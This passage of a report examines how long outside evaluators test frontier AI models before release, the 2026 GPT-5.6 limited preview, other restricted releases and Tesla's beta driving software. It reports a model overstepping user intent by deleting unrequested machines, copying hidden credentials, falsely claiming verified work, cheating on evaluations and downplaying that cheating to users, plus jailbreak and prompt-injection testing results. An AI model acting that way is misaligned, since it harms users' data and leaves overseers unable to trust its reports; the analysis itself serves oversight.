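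xAI may have finished testing Grok 4 before releasing it. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said shortly after the launch that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results until August. xAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators had had more than five weeks with the model, and had finished before most of its own staff could use it. That is longer than any evaluator is known to have had with an OpenAI or Anthropic model in 2025. But xAI did not name the evaluators, so a customer could not ask them what they had found.

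At launch, Google's customers knew that the company said it had tested its model, and OpenAI's customers knew that the company did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. xAI's customers had Hendrycks's statement within about a week. None of these customers had a safety report they could read to judge whether the tests covered their own use.

### How long outside evaluators had

Outsiders may have had little time to test a model even if its system card was published on launch day. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that companies and evaluators have disclosed and quotes their reports. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. However, the Future of Life Institute gives a matching figure for GPT-5 and the same starting date for the British government's tests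 of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
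| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a non-profit that measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests whether they can help people with biological weapons. The UK institute is part of the British government.

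Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. None of the periods in the table is that long, though four came before the code or only weeks after it. GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first version of the model exactly four weeks before the release and spent three weeks testing. Many companies do not say how long outsiders had, so the table may not represent the whole industry. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also found that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks.

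Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will hide its mistakes from its employer. The evaluator builds a simulated office and gives the model a job. In the first run the model misunderstands the task, and in the second a software fault stops it from opening a file, so neither run shows whether the model hides its mistakes. With four weeks, the evaluator can fix the test and repeat it until the result is reliable, but with three days, the evaluator may only have time to run an existing test. A new model may be dangerous in ways that old tests do not measure. Charnock and colleagues point out that rushed tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

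Anthropic gave Apollo one version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model for testing on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's early tests found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made that result weak evidence. Apollo thought designing better experiments would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. Customers who read the card could at least see that the question of serious misbehaviour was still open, which is more useful than a pass based on rushed tests.

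Evaluators may also test a different version of a model from the one customers receive. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during development.

Longer tests also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must assign staff to support the evaluators and may have to delay a release. Giving more people access also increases the risk of a leak, although they argue that safeguards from other industries could manage this risk. Whether an extra two weeks is worthwhile depends on how the evaluator would use them. For a small update to a model that outsiders already know well, three days may be enough.

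### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that these short tests supplement much longer ones. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records OpenAI's statement that more than 100 outside testers worked with versions of GPT-4o "for several months before deployment". The company's own staff can start earlier and see far more of how a model works. GPT-4.5 may therefore have been tested for longer than the seven days METR had.

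OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, before outside testing had finished, but the example is weaker than it sounds. According to the system card, the testing ran from early March to late June, so about ten weeks of testing came before the launch and six weeks after. Some features also reached the public later than the model itself.

OpenAI also rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o. A company representative said that managers had known the schedule would be tight, according to a report carried by the Sun Journal. Staff rehearsed the tests for weeks so they could start as soon as the model was ready. If they found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version it had already tested. The fallback was sensible, but the rehearsals suggest why outsiders get so little time. The final version may exist only briefly before launch, and all testers have to share that time.

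More internal testing also can't replace an independent opinion. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish pre-release findings, and that it has the final say over what goes into the system card. A customer who reads the card on launch day therefore gets OpenAI's account, even of the outside evaluators' work.

### Whether the missing tests caused harm

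In these cases, no injury or financial loss has been publicly traced to a skipped test or a late report. The best-documented effects are offensive replies. Bing users received insults and threats, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Within a week of releasing Grok 4, xAI had to correct it because it searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some questions and gave its surname as "Hitler". Better tests might have caught both faults, but it is less clear that publishing the model card on time would have helped, since a report on dangerous capabilities might not have mentioned either.

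The lack of known harm is only weak evidence that the releases were safe, because nobody was counting cases of harm. Doctors in the plasma programme sent reports on their patients to one registry, whereas Gupta had only a support forum. Harm from a language model can also be hard to recognise. If GPT-4.1 gave a company's customer bad advice, the customer might never learn that a model had written it, let alone which one. A company that sued over the missing system card would have to show that the card would have changed its decision, which is difficult when OpenAI never wrote one.

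## Limited previews of frontier models in 2026

Until 2026, developers mostly chose their own early customers. That June, the US government helped choose who would first use GPT-5.6, a family of three OpenAI models called Sol, Terra and Luna. From 26 June to 9 July, about 20 organisations used the models while OpenAI, outside specialists and a government testing centre were still looking for problems. OpenAI published system cards at the start and end of this preview, so outsiders can compare what the first customers knew with what OpenAI reported 13 days later.

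### How officials came to choose the customers

President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could reduce America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, explains the order's procedure. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. If a model crosses a certain threshold, its developer can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get it, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order does not require developers to get a licence.

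Another law firm's guide, Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, notes that the public may wait longer than 30 days because the partners' access period follows the government's. That sequence would help early customers because officials would finish testing before any customer used the model. The GPT-5.6 preview did not follow it. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reported that the framework was still incomplete when the preview began, and that the government did further testing while the partners were using the models.

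Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. Cooperation was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because the government had made Anthropic cut off access to two of its models earlier that month. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

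Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Constantin reported that officials approved each partner by name, as did *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was to keep advanced hacking abilities away from bad actors and hostile states. Vetting for that purpose can show that a company is unlikely to attack anyone, but it can't show whether the company would notice if the model deleted a customer's records.

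*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names. People who dealt with those companies therefore had no list to check. How the partners accessed the models is also uncertain. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that they used Amazon's Bedrock service, but OpenAI listed only its own API and Codex, its coding tool. If Bloomberg was right, Amazon stood between the developer and the deployer, and reports of problems may have had to pass through it.

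### What OpenAI had tested by 26 June

The partners knew much more on their first day than the first customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4 did. The preview card covered dozens of completed tests.

OpenAI predicted how Sol, the largest model, would behave in ChatGPT by removing the last reply from past conversations and having Sol write a new one. An automated grader checked the new replies for prohibited content. The results suggested that Sol would produce such content about as often as GPT-5.5, the previous model. Sol produced slightly more prohibited sexual content (0.07%, up from 0.05%) and slightly fewer harmful replies about mental health.

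Another test is more relevant to businesses that connect a model to other software. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document, hoping that a model will follow them. When OpenAI tried known attacks of this kind through search and similar tools, Sol resisted 91% of them, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4. That is a large improvement, but a product that reads thousands of outside documents a day would still need other protection.

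OpenAI rated all three models "High" for both biological and hacking capability, one level below the highest rating, "Critical". The evidence was mixed on whether Sol was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Irregular, a security company that tested Sol for OpenAI, judged it equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which was already in public use. But Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including one that let users with read-only access to a database change and delete its contents.

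METR tried to measure how long a task Sol could complete on its own. According to OpenAI's summary, Sol cheated unusually often, by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods, and METR did not consider the result a reliable measure of Sol's ability. So a developer can truthfully report that an evaluator has finished its work even when the main question remains unanswered.

The largest piece of unfinished work concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model gives help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on a powerful chip to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. With blocking turned off, its best attack let the model complete 83% of a set of hacking tasks. The attack succeeded 10% of the time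 against the first version of the safeguards, and never after OpenAI improved them.

That result covers one attack that OpenAI already knew about. Human testers were still looking for others, and OpenAI described its safeguards as "sufficient for the preview period". Expanded access follows similar reasoning, with stricter conditions for larger groups. The argument works well for deliberate misuse, because 20 vetted organisations are unlikely to include a criminal gang, but less well for accidents, because a single approved company may serve millions of people.

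### A model that did more than its users asked

The preview card also disclosed a fault much like the unrequested cancellation in the insurance case. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. It gave three examples from its own staff's work:

- A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Sol could not find them, so it deleted material on three others without asking and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost.
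- Sol edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not.
- When a job could not read its files, Sol searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it only to keep the job running.

To estimate how common this was, OpenAI cut off recorded coding sessions partway and had each model continue from the same point. Another model imitated the software tools, so nothing real could be deleted. An automated monitor read the models' reasoning and graded their behaviour from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. That level covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. OpenAI never saw Sol reach level 4, which covers harmful actions that are part of a broader plan.

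The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also saw a similar increase in real use by its staff. However, it called the absolute rates low, and other tests showed the opposite trend. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had finished its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

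OpenAI suspected that Sol overstepped partly because it was more persistent, especially when set to think for a long time. Instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. Deployers therefore have some control over this risk, because they write the instructions and decide what the model may delete. OpenAI also told users to supervise Sol during long coding tasks.

This disclosure matters for responsibility, because a partner that let Sol delete live records unsupervised and lost them could hardly claim it had no warning. But OpenAI cautioned that the simulation measured risk inside its own company better than outside it. Partners could not tell from the card how often Sol would overstep in a bank or on a telephone line, and some of the first evidence would come from their own use.

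### What had changed by 9 July

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the government's extra tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the models two days later. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after exchanges with the administration.

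The second card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), accompanied the general release. Much of it repeats the first, but the differences are informative.

| | Preview card, 26 June | General-release card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
| Dangerous hacking cases that the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
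| Dangerous biology cases that it caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Outside attempts to break the safeguards | Mentioned only in general terms | Four private groups' findings fixed; the UK AI Security Institute had succeeded in every round |
| Doing more than the user intended | More often than GPT-5.5, at low absolute rates | The same warning, word for word |

The most important addition came from the UK institute, which had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing so far, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find more like them. The institute had better access than a real attacker, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the monitoring system's reasoning, so an outsider would probably need longer. The preview ended because the government cleared the release, not because testers had run out of successful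 attacks, and OpenAI said that testing would continue afterwards.

Four private groups had also been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, more than three weeks before the first partner got access. OpenAI said it had fixed everything they found before the general release. The groups' work overlapped with the preview, so it is hard to tell which improvements came from the partners, the government or the hired testers. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), credits both expert organisations and partners with helping to "pressure-test defenses".

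OpenAI also said that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those of earlier models, but this comparison doesn't measure what the preview achieved. The claim also seems to conflict with the table, since the monitoring system caught about the same share of dangerous cases in both cards, and OpenAI rated Sol's reasoning monitor as comparable to GPT-5.5's. The two figures probably measure different things. The table's figures come from a fixed set of test cases, while "potentially harmful activity" can include many borderline requests. A company can block far more of these by being stricter, but some of the extra requests it blocks will be legitimate.

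The UK institute's tests also produced new evidence of overstepping. Sol tried to cheat in 12% of the institute's hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. In another set of tests, Sol often played down its cheating in messages to the user while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. Automated monitors with access only to its actions were much less reliable than those with access to its reasoning. Partners who had only the preview card lacked this warning against relying on the model's own account of its work.

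### Why OpenAI wanted legitimate users to run into the safeguards

A safeguard can fail by letting an attacker through or by blocking legitimate work. Hired attackers are good at finding the first kind of failure but reveal little about the second. When OpenAI announced the preview, it warned partners that its filters might block or delay legitimate requests, and said the preview was partly "designed to test" how often this happened.

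A made-up example shows why developers need real customers to test a filter. Suppose partners send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 80% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will block 80 malicious requests and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests would be legitimate, even though the filter looks accurate in the laboratory. The result depends on what people normally ask for, which the developer can't know precisely until customers use the model.

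The problem is worse in computer security because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Someone repairing a flaw may first need to show that it can be exploited. OpenAI's tests of the model alone were encouraging in biology, another sensitive field, where Sol refused about 1% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5. But those tests left out the filters around the model, which can block a request that the model itself would answer.

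OpenAI said in June that partners' feedback would help it reduce unnecessary blocking. In July it released the models with deliberately cautious settings, let users resend a blocked request to a less capable model, and promised to reduce the inconvenience later. The cautious settings were defensible while the UK institute was still getting past the filters. But OpenAI gave no figure in its announcement for how often the filters had blocked partners' legitimate work, so outsiders cannot tell how well this part of the experiment went.

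### Were the partners customers or test subjects?

The partners both paid to use Sol and supplied information that OpenAI said it needed before a wider release. They paid $5 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to Sol and $30 per million that it produced, the same prices everyone else paid after 9 July. Many software companies run trials on this basis, and a business that wants a head start may consider it a good bargain.

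The arrangement was fair for the experiment with the filters because the main harm was a delayed or refused request, and the partner that suffered it had been warned and had agreed to take part. An unwanted deletion, however, can destroy something that belongs to the partner's own customer, who never agreed to the risk and may never have heard of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI said on its help page for the preview that participation was by invitation, that only approved accounts had access and that some requests might take longer. It asked partners to send feedback to their account representative and technical problems to its support team. The page includes no duty to report harm, no reporting deadline and no list of events to report, though a partner's private contract may have included them. Expanded access rules, by contrast, set deadlines for reporting serious, unexpected reactions.

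Feedback through an account representative is a reasonable way to learn about blocked requests, the least important harm, because the customer notices them at once and wants them fixed. It is less useful when the model oversteps. The customer may not notice a wrong deletion for weeks, especially if the model reports success, and may not want to admit to a supplier that it left the model unsupervised.

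Some companies had used a version of GPT-5.6 even earlier, as OpenAI indicated when it told organisations with previous "alpha" access that they were not guaranteed a place in the preview. The preview card did not exist until 26 June, so whatever those organisations knew before then came from OpenAI privately.

Use may also have spread beyond the companies that OpenAI chose. In its July announcement, published on the day of the general release, OpenAI quoted a founder of Lovable, whose software builds apps for its customers. He said that GPT-5.6 needed roughly 25% fewer steps than the previous model and got stuck 15% less often, and he described these as results for Lovable's users. Some of those users may therefore have built apps with the model before it was public, although Lovable could also have got these figures from its own tests.

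### Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

Two other previews in 2026 were limited mainly because of what the models could do. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. According to O'Brien, Anthropic had warned that hackers could use Mythos to threaten critical networks because it was so good at finding flaws.

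More testing of a model like this would not remove the reason for limiting access, and might strengthen it. The people most at risk are those whose computers an attacker could break into if the model leaked or a partner misused it, rather than the partners' customers. Vetting partners makes much more sense for this risk than for accidental deletions. Limiting access to vetted partners also gives defenders a head start on attackers.

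That head start can be short. OpenAI put Sol on general sale about three months after Project Glasswing began. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and that Mythos Preview scored 74.2%. The scores come from tests with reduced safeguards, so ordinary customers did not get all of that ability. However, the UK institute's jailbreaks show that a skilled attacker might recover much of it.

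Google initially kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns. It gave cyber defenders access on 30 September and everyone else access on 13 October, after a 13-day preview, the same length as GPT-5.6's. The choice of defenders suggests that Google limited access mainly because of the model's capabilities, since defenders gain most from early access to a model that could also help attackers. But if Google also used those 13 days to check the model's reliability, the defenders were testing it as well as using it.

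| Release | First users | Main reason for limiting access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Organisations in Project Glasswing | Capability |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | About 20 partners | Both: hacking capability and unfinished tests of the safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | Cyber defenders | Apparently capability |

### How customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and took both offline within days. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on them, citing national security. Fortune reported that the controls forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access, and O'Brien described the order as a ban on use by foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality, including that of foreign employees at American companies.

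American customers therefore lost access to models that the order did not forbid them to use. Businesses that had already switched to Fable 5 had to return to an older model or find another supplier. A company that loses its model overnight must either suspend its service or switch to a replacement without the kind of testing that Parloa did. A sudden withdrawal meant to improve safety can thus push companies into using models they have not checked.

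Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the government allowed roughly 100 companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and that it restored the model worldwide the next day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for nearly three weeks.

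Many security experts thought the order was a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the industry believed it had a factual basis. He had read an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, and saw no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. The decision to include Fable 5 was harder to understand because Anthropic had presented it as a safer version of Mythos.

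Stamos works for an AI security company, and the government may have had unpublished evidence. But if equally capable models were available elsewhere, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers and took a useful tool away from defenders. The government's decision to restore it so soon also suggests that the danger was smaller than officials first thought, or that Anthropic had found a way to reduce it.

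Officials removed Fable 5 within days of its launch, whereas the drug Makena stayed on sale for four years after its trial failed. Removing a product quickly is valuable when it is dangerous, but Makena's owner could challenge the FDA's published evidence at a hearing before the withdrawal, and patients could follow the argument. Customers who build on a newly released model may lose it with little notice, so they have to keep the old version ready.

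### GPT-6.1 Astra and the staged reviews

OpenAI decided that GPT-5.6's safeguards were good enough for a small group and continued to work on them. It later decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's own standard in September. Both decisions may have been right, since a model that is safe enough for 20 supervised partners may not be safe enough for everyone, and some models are not safe enough even for a group that small.

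A company offered a preview cannot know in advance whether it will have to rebuild a product that uses the model. GPT-5.6 went on general sale after 13 days, but a customer who had built a product around Astra would have had to rebuild it. This is another reason for early customers to begin with simulated work, as Parloa did, and to put a model into live service only after the developer has decided to release it.

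In November, OpenAI described a more formal process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release. Two reviews are better than a single decision just before launch, because reviewers can stop a model while only a few people depend on it. The company also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

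It also makes sense to look for overstepping during staff use. OpenAI found Sol's unwanted deletions in its own employees' work, where the people affected could object and the company could read the model's reasoning. But a limited preview falls between staff use and general release, and the protection for early customers depends on which review OpenAI applies. If it treats a preview as a release, the partners get a model that has passed the final review; otherwise, they may be using one that OpenAI will later decide to withhold.

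## Tesla's beta driving software and the people who never agreed to it

OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 on about 20 companies before selling it to everyone, but Tesla sold unfinished driving software directly to ordinary car owners, who used it on public roads. Tesla labelled the software "beta", meaning that users were still helping to test it. Owners could read the warnings and decide whether to take the risk, but other people on the road had no choice.

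### What owners bought and what Tesla got back

Tesla has two main driver-assistance products, which journalists often confuse. Autopilot combines cruise control that slows for traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane and which Tesla labelled "beta". Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also change lanes, make turns and follow a route almost anywhere, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. Tesla called it FSD Beta before adding "Supervised" to the name. With either product, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

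According to a Quimbee case summary, drivers who turned on Autopilot saw, in addition to warnings in the owner's manual, an on-screen message to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to override the system. Such a message tells drivers how to behave, but to judge the risk, they would also need to know how often the software fails.

In return, Tesla gets data from its cars. They report serious crashes over the mobile network, and those using FSD also send video. According to a Reuters investigation (2026), hundreds of workers in a Utah office label these clips as good or bad driving to train the software. FSD owners, who could pay $99 a month, were therefore both customers and a source of test data, like the GPT-5.6 partners.

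### What the regulator found

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit a series of emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 relevant. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road, and in the remaining 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) separately lists 75 FSD Beta crashes, one of them fatal.

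NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them new software with stronger warnings. Tesla had also recalled FSD that February, over what the safety engineer Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls "dangerous driving behavior".

| Product | What NHTSA is investigating | Opened | Crashes | Status |
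|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Whether it keeps drivers attentive | 2021 | 467 relevant, 13 fatal | Closed April 2024 |
| Autopilot | Whether the 2023 recall fixed the problem | April 2024 | Not applicable | Active in May 2026 |
| FSD | Failures in glare, fog and similar conditions | October 2024 | 9, one fatal | Upgraded in March 2026 |
| FSD | Running red lights and turning into oncoming traffic | October 2025 | 14 at opening, with 23 people injured | Active in May 2026 |

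The red-light figures come from Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, and the poor-visibility figures come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The visibility investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

In July 2026 the agency closed an investigation into complaints of unexpected braking, covering 695,000 Teslas, because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A driver's use of the software doesn't prove that the software caused a crash. After a Tesla killed a 76-year-old woman in her Texas home in June 2026, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated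 Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly US crashes. It is often hard to tell whether a driver was using Autopilot or FSD. Tesla regularly redacts details of FSD crashes from the public version of its reports to NHTSA, and is the only company to do so, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

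### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

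A product is defective under Florida law if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. (The European Union has its own new rules, which expressly cover software.) The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have included three features, which U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in arguing for Tesla's side:

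- a location limit that kept drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

They also claimed that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The Chamber says that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake when nothing is there and be hit from behind.

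In *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, Stempel (2025) reports that McGee, the driver, admitted he had not been driving safely but testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Judge Beth Bloom therefore ruled that he was not automatically the only one responsible and let a jury decide.

### How the jury divided the damages

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and added punitive damages, which do not depend on a defendant's share of the fault. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) gives the main figures.

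| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims | Set by the jury | $129 million |
| McGee's share | 67% × $129 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% × $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Set by the jury | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the verdict did not order him to pay his $86.4 million share. Few drivers could pay that much. When a court assigns most of the responsibility to a user, the injured person may bear whatever part of the loss the user can't pay. In this case the punitive damages more than made up the difference, but they are the part of the award most likely to be reduced.

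The two sides agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times compensation, but they disagree about how much of the compensation counts. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla counts only its own share. That would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million and Tesla's total bill at about $170 million. The plaintiffs count the whole $129 million, so their cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. Tesla also argued that the compensation should be $69 million at most, according to Newsio (2025). Its share would then be about $23 million, and its total about $91 million under its reading of the cap.

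Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). The company has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

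Tesla has a reasonable chance of at least a reduction. In February 2025 a Florida state appeals court barred punitive damages over another 2019 crash. The court ruled that the dead driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its software would cause death or serious injury (Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

### Does a warning transfer the risk to the driver?

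The jury held Tesla partly responsible despite its warnings. The driver, who ignored the instruction to pay attention and was looking for a phone at 62 miles per hour, received two-thirds of the blame, which seems fair. But a warning works only if people notice and believe it. Judge Bloom let the failure-to-warn claim go to trial partly because drivers might struggle to find the warnings about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

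The name "Autopilot" also undermines the warning. NHTSA noted that it suggests the driver is not in control, while other carmakers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, sent a similar message about FSD in November 2025, when he told shareholders, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive". Tesla still instructed drivers on its website to supervise FSD actively.

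McGee knew that taking his eyes off the road was dangerous, but he still thought the car would stop. A clear statement of what Autopilot could not detect might have corrected that belief. The Chamber objects that a better warning would have changed nothing because everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous, and it may be right about McGee.

### Does a supervising driver make early release safe?

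NHTSA's crash data suggest that people supervise Autopilot badly. Investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with at least ten seconds. A car at McGee's speed travels about 450 feet in five seconds. In a larger group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

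These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were paying attention. Autopilot's design may also have discouraged them from taking part in the driving, because Autosteer switched off when a driver adjusted the steering. Other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

Crash records don't include the crashes that drivers prevented by taking over. Some of the Utah workers told Reuters that they had seen drivers using FSD take over at the last second to avoid hitting pedestrians. So supervision prevents some crashes, perhaps many. But attention is likely to fade as the software improves, because a driver who has made a hundred trips without trouble has little reason to expect any on the next one. OpenAI's advice to supervise Sol during long coding tasks depends on the same kind of attention.

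### Can data from customers' cars replace testing?

Millions of cars encounter situations that test engineers would not think of. In one case, sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch, blinded a camera and shut down FSD. But Reuters reports that a social media video prompted Tesla to start working on the problem.

Tesla's automatic reports miss many crashes. Cars mostly send them when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. A severe crash can also destroy the antenna that sends the report. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not reported to Tesla. In the Benavides case, an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million*.

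Even good data can come too late to prevent harm. In November 2023, one person died in a crash involving FSD in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA the following June, and the next day it began developing an update to FSD's system for detecting poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified.

Tesla prepared more carefully when it planned to carry passengers without a driver at the wheel. Before it launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, workers spent months filming and labelling the streets in a limited zone, former employees told Reuters. At launch, the cars also carried human safety monitors.

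### Tesla's safety statistics

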